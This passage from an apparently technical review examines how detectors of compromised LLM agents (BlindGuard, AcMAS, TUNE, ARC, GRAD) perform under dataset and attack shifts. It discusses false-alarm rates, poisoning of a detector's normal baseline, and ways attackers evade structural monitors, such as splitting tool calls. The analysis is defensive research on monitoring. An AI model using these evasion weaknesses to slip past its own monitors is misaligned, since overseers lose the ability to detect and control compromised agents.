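|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 |
| Llama, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
| Claude, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 |
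| Claude, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |

With Llama, more than nine in ten alarms would be false on either benchmark. Claude had much higher precision on AgentDojo, although the two models' AUROCs there were almost identical. That precision is uncertain, with an interval from 0.203 to 0.591, and Claude did worse than Llama on AgentDrift. An operator therefore couldn't have predicted the precision from the AUROC or from a test on the other benchmark.

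Monitors can differ partly because they use the scoring scale differently. Gosmar and Dahl (2025), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, had two language models rate the risk of 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks, for a system of travel-planning agents. With the same thresholds, Gemma 4 12B caught 83.8% of the attacks and Qwen3 8B caught 43.4%.

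They then chose a new threshold for each model on half of the data and tested it on the other half. Qwen3's detection rate rose from 39.7% to 68.9%, while its false-positive rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.1%. The new threshold caught almost half of the attacks that Qwen3 had missed, but choosing it required labelled attacks. Precision was also higher than it would be if attacks were rare, because half of the test messages were attacks. In the main test, Gemma 4 flagged 11.4% of harmless messages and had a precision of 0.88. If 2% of messages were attacks, its precision would be 0.13.

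### Flagging exactly three agents

In BlindGuard's main tests, Miao and colleagues always flag three agents instead of choosing a threshold, and they give several reasons. Every test has exactly three compromised agents, so a fixed number keeps the evaluation consistent. Some competing detectors give nearly every agent a high score, so a simple threshold would cut off the whole group. A fixed number also prevents any method from gaining an advantage through a better-tuned threshold.

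These are reasonable grounds for comparing detectors, but a real defender would have to guess how many agents to flag. When Miao and colleagues flagged two agents instead of three, ASR@3 with BlindGuard was 23% to 34%, depending on the layout. Flagging three had given 19% to 27% for prompt injection on MMLU, which appears to be the same test because the figures without a defence match.

The opposite error, a false alarm, occurs when no agent is attacking. If a detector must flag three agents in every conversation, its false-positive rate in a group of eight normal agents is 37.5%, however good its ranking is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 conversations contain three attackers each and that the detector always ranks them first. It raises 3,000 alarms, of which 60 are correct, so its precision is 2%. Under this rule, precision can never exceed the share of conversations under attack.

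False alarms had little effect on accuracy when Miao and colleagues ran BlindGuard without attackers. On one set of CSQA questions, the group of agents scored 90.0% without a defence and 88.3% to 90.0% with BlindGuard. On another, it scored 100% either way. They conclude that BlindGuard is safe to deploy in this respect. But all the agents in these tests answer the same question, so the group can easily do without some of their messages.

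Isolating an agent does more harm in groups with specialised roles. *When Agents Go Rogue* tested a team of five agents on multi-step questions, with separate agents for jobs such as retrieving documents and selecting evidence. Under attack, the team completed 98% of its tasks when AcMAS corrected the activations of flagged agents, but only 68% when the same detector isolated them. Wrongly isolating a normal agent would disrupt the team's work in the same way.

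### BlindGuard with a fixed threshold

Miao and colleagues also tested a version of BlindGuard that flags agents by comparing their anomaly scores with a fixed threshold of 0.5. The table gives ASR@3 on CSQA questions as a percentage.

| Attack and layout | No defence | Fixed threshold | Three agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, chain | 42.3 | 22.4 | 23.7 |
| Prompt injection, tree | 33.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
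| Prompt injection, star | 50.3 | 27.0 | 22.0 |
| Prompt injection, random | 42.0 | 29.3 | 30.0 |
| Memory poisoning, chain | 26.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Memory poisoning, tree | 21.3 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Memory poisoning, star | 27.0 | 15.7 | 9.3 |
| Memory poisoning, random | 24.0 | 15.0 | 8.7 |

The threshold matched or slightly beat the fixed number in five of the eight tests. In the other three, ASR@3 was 5 to 6 points higher, though still well below its level without a defence. BlindGuard can therefore reduce the spread of an attack without needing the number of attackers as an input.

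The results don't show how many normal agents the threshold flagged, and Miao and colleagues report no test of this version without attackers. They tested this version only on CSQA, so it's unclear whether a threshold of 0.5 would suit another dataset.

The meaning of the 0.5 threshold is unclear. In the earlier example with three attackers among eight agents, BlindGuard's scores were −0.76 for normal agents and −0.66 for malicious ones. A threshold of 0.5 would flag none of them, which suggests that Miao and colleagues rescaled the scores first, but they don't describe how. If they set the lowest score in each conversation to 0 and the highest to 1, the detector would always flag at least one agent, even in a group with no attacker.

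## What helps a detector transfer?

A new threshold can limit false alarms, but it can't correct a bad ranking. To improve the ranking, an operator has to change what the detector treats as normal, what information it receives or how it learns. Some simple changes have helped, such as hiding tool names during training or, in XG-Guard, recalculating the theme for each conversation. Another option is an untrained monitor, which avoids learning from a single benchmark.

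Adapting a detector to a new dataset is a different problem from catching an unknown attack. In the earlier numerical example, the normal agents' mean moved from 0 to 1.5 while a new attack had a mean of 0.5, and the AUROC fell to 0.28. If the operator then learns the new normal mean exactly and the detector measures each agent's distance from 1.5, the false alarm rate at the same threshold of 2 falls from 31% to its original 5%. But the AUROC rises to only 0.64, and the detector catches only 16% of the attacks, because this attack is close to normal behaviour.

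### Collecting new normal records

The most direct remedy is to give the detector examples of normal behaviour in the new setting. This is cheap for AcMAS, the detector in *When Agents Go Rogue*, because its model of normal behaviour is just an average. When an agent replies, AcMAS reads the activations in the last layer of the agent's language model at the final token, which form a list of numbers *h*. It scales this list to length 1 and compares it with *μ*, the average of the scaled lists from known normal agents:

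*δ* = 1 − (*h*/‖*h*‖) · *μ*

The dot stands for the inner product, so *δ* is small when the agent's list points in nearly the same direction as the average. AcMAS flags the agent if *δ* is above 0.12.

In the tests that moved AcMAS from CSQA to InjecAgent and PoisonRAG, the researchers started with an average of 100 normal CSQA records. They then added normal records from the new dataset without removing the old ones.

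| New normal records | F1, InjecAgent | False alarms, InjecAgent | F1, PoisonRAG | False alarms, PoisonRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.49 | 100% |
| 50 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.56 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 100% | 0.83 | 19% |
| 150 | 0.58 | 70% | 0.90 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.86 | 16% | 0.92 | 7% |
| 300 | 0.92 | 7% | 0.93 | 6% |

An F1 of 0.49 is a complete failure here, because a detector that flags every agent scores about the same when a third of the agents are malicious. With 300 new records, F1 was almost as high as in the main tests, where the average came from the test dataset itself (0.93 on InjecAgent and 0.95 on PoisonRAG).

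Recovery took so many records partly because the old ones stayed in the average. Suppose, as a simplification, that all normal records in a dataset point in one direction, and that the CSQA direction and the new one have a cosine similarity of 0.6. With *n* new records in the average, a normal agent in the new setting gets

*δ* = 0.4 × 100/(100 + *n*)

*δ* is 0.4 with no new records, 0.2 with 100 and 0.1 with 300. The false alarms therefore stop only after about 233 new records. If the operator discards the CSQA records instead, *δ* falls to zero with the first new record.

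Real records vary, so a new average needs more than one record. *When Agents Go Rogue* states that 50 to 100 records are enough to recompute the average from scratch, but it gives no detailed results for doing this after a change of dataset. The estimate is plausible because F1 levelled off at around 50 records when the average and the test data came from the same dataset.

Both the dataset and the type of attack changed in these tests, with tool attacks in InjecAgent and memory poisoning in PoisonRAG. The best thresholds for five datasets, chosen using labelled attacks, were all between 0.10 and 0.14, so one threshold may suit several datasets once each has its own average. However, all five were tested with the same language model, and their attacks differed clearly from normal behaviour. The recovery therefore doesn't show that AcMAS would catch an attack that leaves the activations nearly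 normal.

AcMAS also needs the language model's activations, which online model services don't usually provide. The paper argues that operators often keep sensitive tasks on models they run themselves, where AcMAS would work. Each language model needs its own average, so an operator who replaces the model has to collect normal records again even if the tasks stay the same.

The new records must be free of attacks. In the simplified picture above, suppose an attack has a *δ* of 0.15 when the average is clean, so AcMAS flags it. If a fifth of the supposedly normal records contain that attack, the average moves towards it, the attack's *δ* falls to 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, and AcMAS misses it. *When Agents Go Rogue* suggests adding only records that the detector classifies as normal. But this filter would have rejected every new record at first, so someone would have to check the first ones another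 way.

### Adjusting unlabelled data at test time

In *Correcting False Alarms from Unseen*, Pan and colleagues try to avoid this checking by adapting to unlabelled data. Their method, TUNE, leaves the trained detector unchanged and adjusts its input. A small neural network *f* adds a correction to each node's features:

*x*′ = *x* + *f*(*x*)

The aim is to make unfamiliar normal nodes look more like familiar ones. Without labels, TUNE can't check directly whether a correction improves detection, so it relies on the fact that unfamiliar nodes distort their neighbours' representations. TUNE computes each node's representation twice, once with information from its neighbours and once from the node alone. For the second version, it also estimates what undisturbed neighbours would have contributed. It then adjusts *f* to bring the two representations closer together.

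TUNE learns to make this estimate from the nodes that the detector most confidently rates as normal in both versions, on the assumption that they really are normal. If a change of dataset has reversed the detector's ranking, those nodes may include many attackers. TUNE also treats a difference between the two representations as a sign of new normal behaviour, although an attacker can also cause such a difference by disturbing its neighbours.

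Pan and colleagues tested TUNE on eight graphs from domains such as online shopping, social networks and finance. They grouped the normal nodes in each graph into clusters and kept the smallest cluster out of training. TUNE raised the average AUROC of three supervised detectors on every graph. For BWGNN, the gain averaged about 5 points, ranging from 1.7 on Reddit to 12.8 on Questions, a graph of question-and-answer site users.

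On the Amazon graph, a basic graph neural network had an AUROC of 21, meaning it usually ranked normal examples as more suspicious than anomalies. TUNE raised the AUROC to 55, which is barely better than chance, and the result varied widely between runs. Adaptation can also make a detector worse. GTrans, an adaptation method designed for ordinary classification, lowered BWGNN's AUROC on all seven graphs that it could process.

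The anomalies in these tests came from the same graphs as those in training, so the results don't show whether TUNE helps with unknown attacks. None of the graphs contains language-model agents. A group of eight agents would also give TUNE very few nodes to learn from.

### Training on many graphs

Developers train generalist detectors on several graphs instead of one. *Is Real-World Training Data Necessary for Generalist Graph Anomaly Detection?* (2026) describes the goal as a detector that can score any unseen graph without retraining. In *From Few-Shot to Zero-Shot* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues trained a detector called ARC on four labelled graphs and tested it on 13 others.

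ARC first makes different graphs comparable, because nodes may have 25 features in one graph and more than 8,000 in another. It compresses the features to a fixed number and sorts them by how much each one differs between linked nodes. It then represents each node by how it differs from its neighbourhood. Finally, it approximates this representation with a weighted mixture of the representations of ten known normal nodes from the new graph. The more the approximation differs from the original, the higher the node's anomaly score.

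A second version, ARCzero, doesn't need nodes known to be normal. It uses clustering to pick ten typical nodes and scores the rest against them. It then replaces the ten with the nodes that scored lowest, repeats the process, and averages the scores from all rounds.

The table gives the AUROC on eight of the test graphs, which are of the same general kinds as the training graphs. DOMINANT, TAM and ARC were all trained on the same four graphs.

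| Test graph | DOMINANT | TAM | ARC | ARCzero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 66.5 | 62.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| CiteSeer | 69.5 | 72.3 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| ACM | 70.1 | 74.4 | 79.9 | 78.8 |
| BlogCatalog | 74.3 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| Facebook | 51.0 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.3 |
| Weibo | 92.9 | 71.5 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
| Reddit | 50.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| Amazon | 48.9 | 56.1 | 80.7 | 83.8 |

ARC beat both older methods on seven of the eight graphs, although its lead on BlogCatalog was negligible. Liu and colleagues also report strong results on the other five graphs, which come from domains not included in training, such as payments and crowdsourcing.

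However, the anomalies may not have been new to ARC. Two of its three best scores are on CiteSeer and Cora, which are citation graphs with artificially inserted anomalies. PubMed, one of its training graphs, is also this kind of graph. Results on graphs with real anomalies were more mixed, from 60 on Reddit to 89 on Weibo.

ARC also depends heavily on its normal reference nodes. When Liu and colleagues replaced the comparison with these nodes by an ordinary classifier, performance fell almost to chance on most of the graphs. Training on several graphs was therefore not enough without examples of normal nodes from the new graph.

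None of the 17 graphs contains language-model agents, and the smallest has 1,081 nodes. A group of eight agents can't supply ten normal agents, so an operator would have to take them from earlier conversations. ARCzero might also pick attackers as its typical nodes more often, because 37.5% of the agents in the standard multi-agent tests are anomalous, compared with at most 22% of the nodes in any of these graphs. But the features should be easier to make comparable with agents, because SentenceBERT produces the same kind of embedding for every text.

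*Towards Generalist Graph-Level Anomaly Detection* (2026) extends this approach to whole graphs, which might help detect attacks that involve an entire conversation. The paper describes adapting efficiently to new domains from a few normal examples as an open problem.

### Recording actions instead of words

Changing a detector's features can help it catch unknown attacks. Iyer (2026), in *Structural Representations for Cross-Attack Generalization in AI Agent Threat Detection*, compared two ways of describing the same single-agent records. The text version has 26 labels, including some that depend on wording, such as one for phrases typical of injected instructions. The structural version has nine labels for events such as a user message, a tool call or an error, and leaves out the messages' content. If a user asks for a file, the record becomes the sequence "user message, assistant reply,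 tool call, arguments, tool result, final output".

The study used 2,500 synthetic records, half of them malicious. Iyer trained supervised detectors on all but one attack family and tested them on the one left out. A third version combined both descriptions and learned how much weight to give each. The table lists the AUROCs.

| Attack family absent from training | Structure | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
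| Uncategorised attacks | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| Tool hijacking | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Data theft | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Prompt injection | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Social engineering | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The structural version did much better than the text version on attacks that change how an agent uses its tools. It did worse on social engineering, where the attacker relies on persuasion and the evidence is mostly in the wording. The combined version did best on social engineering but lost much of the structural version's advantage on data theft and tool hijacking.

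The synthetic records may exaggerate this advantage. The structural detector's AUROC was higher on the uncategorised attacks (0.97) than on attack families it had trained on (0.93), which suggests that the uncategorised attacks were easy to recognise from their structure. The text version relies on keywords and fixed rules, so the comparison doesn't show that structure would beat SentenceBERT embeddings. All the normal records also came from the same simulation. In the tests by Abbasi and colleagues, a behaviour model that made little use of text performed well with new tools but did no better than chance on a new benchmark.

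Iyer acknowledges that attackers could split up their tool calls or make malicious records look like normal ones. Structure also provides almost no information when agents only discuss a question, because an agent that argues for New Hampshire produces the same sequence of events as one that argues for England.

### Adding an expert for each new task

Operators can also keep training a detector as new tasks arrive, but it may then forget what it learned earlier. *GRAD* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a supervised detector that avoids most of this forgetting. It represents a single agent's run as a graph of operations. For each new task, it trains a new component, called an expert, on labelled examples and leaves the old experts unchanged. It assigns each run to the expert whose training examples had the most similar size and mix of operations.

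GRAD reached a final accuracy of 77.9% after training on labelled examples from three datasets, one dataset after another. A single detector trained on each new dataset and some saved older examples reached 64.8%. This result shows that GRAD can adapt to new datasets and retain what it learned, but it doesn't show that GRAD can detect something new, because it had trained on all three datasets.

In a separate test, Song and colleagues kept whole attack families out of training. The result depended on how they calculated the average.

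| Method | Every case counts equally | Every family counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| GRAD's experts | 51.1% | 47.5% |
| Single detector with saved examples | 39.2% | 53.5% |

An average over cases gives more weight to large families. For example, if a detector is right on 80 of the 90 cases in one large family and wrong on every case in two families of five, its accuracy is 80% by case but only about 30% by family. GRAD's lead therefore came from the larger families. Guessing would give 50% if attacks and normal runs were equally common, so neither method showed much ability to recognise the missing families.

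GRAD also performed worse on new examples of a familiar type of attack. A decomposition attack splits a harmful goal into steps that each look harmless. GRAD's AUROC for these attacks was 0.970 on the original test set, but it fell to 0.615 on 188 new examples that Song and colleagues generated with a language model from 47 tasks. At a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, GRAD caught 43.5% of the new attacks and flagged 34.0% of the normal examples.

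Training on labelled data from both settings worked much better. Song and colleagues trained versions of the detector on decomposition attacks, on runs from a separate simulated environment, and on both.

| Trained on | AUROC, decomposition attacks | AUROC, simulated environment |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition attacks | 94.3 | 68.6 |
| Simulated environment | 50.3 | 94.8 |
| Both | 96.9 | 96.1 |

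The 96.1 may be slightly too high, because the researchers also used those test runs to decide whether the combined detector was good enough to deploy. Even so, the table shows that one detector can handle both settings if it has labelled examples from each.

### How do the remedies compare?

AcMAS is the only one of these methods with results from groups of language-model agents. Pan and colleagues introduced new normal nodes but kept the same source of anomalies, whereas Iyer introduced new attacks but kept the same source of normal records, so success in one test is not evidence of success in the other. The last column uses several measures, so readers can't use it to rank the methods.

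| Remedy | Data needed from the new setting | Access needed | Shift tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New normal records (AcMAS) | Up to 300 normal records in the tests | Activations of the agents' language model | New dataset and attack family | F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.92 and 0.93 |
| Test-time adjustment (TUNE) | Unlabelled data with reliably normal cases | Node features, links and the detector's internal layers | New kinds of normal node | AUROC rose for three detectors on all eight graphs |
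| Training on many graphs (ARC) | Ten normal nodes, or none for ARCzero | Node features and links | New graphs | AUROC of 60 to 91 on eight graphs |
| Structural features (Iyer) | None | A log of messages and tool calls | New attack family | AUROC of 0.67 to 0.97 |
| An expert for each task (GRAD) | Labelled examples of each new task | A record of the agent's operations | New attack family | Accuracy of 51.1% by case and 47.5% by family |
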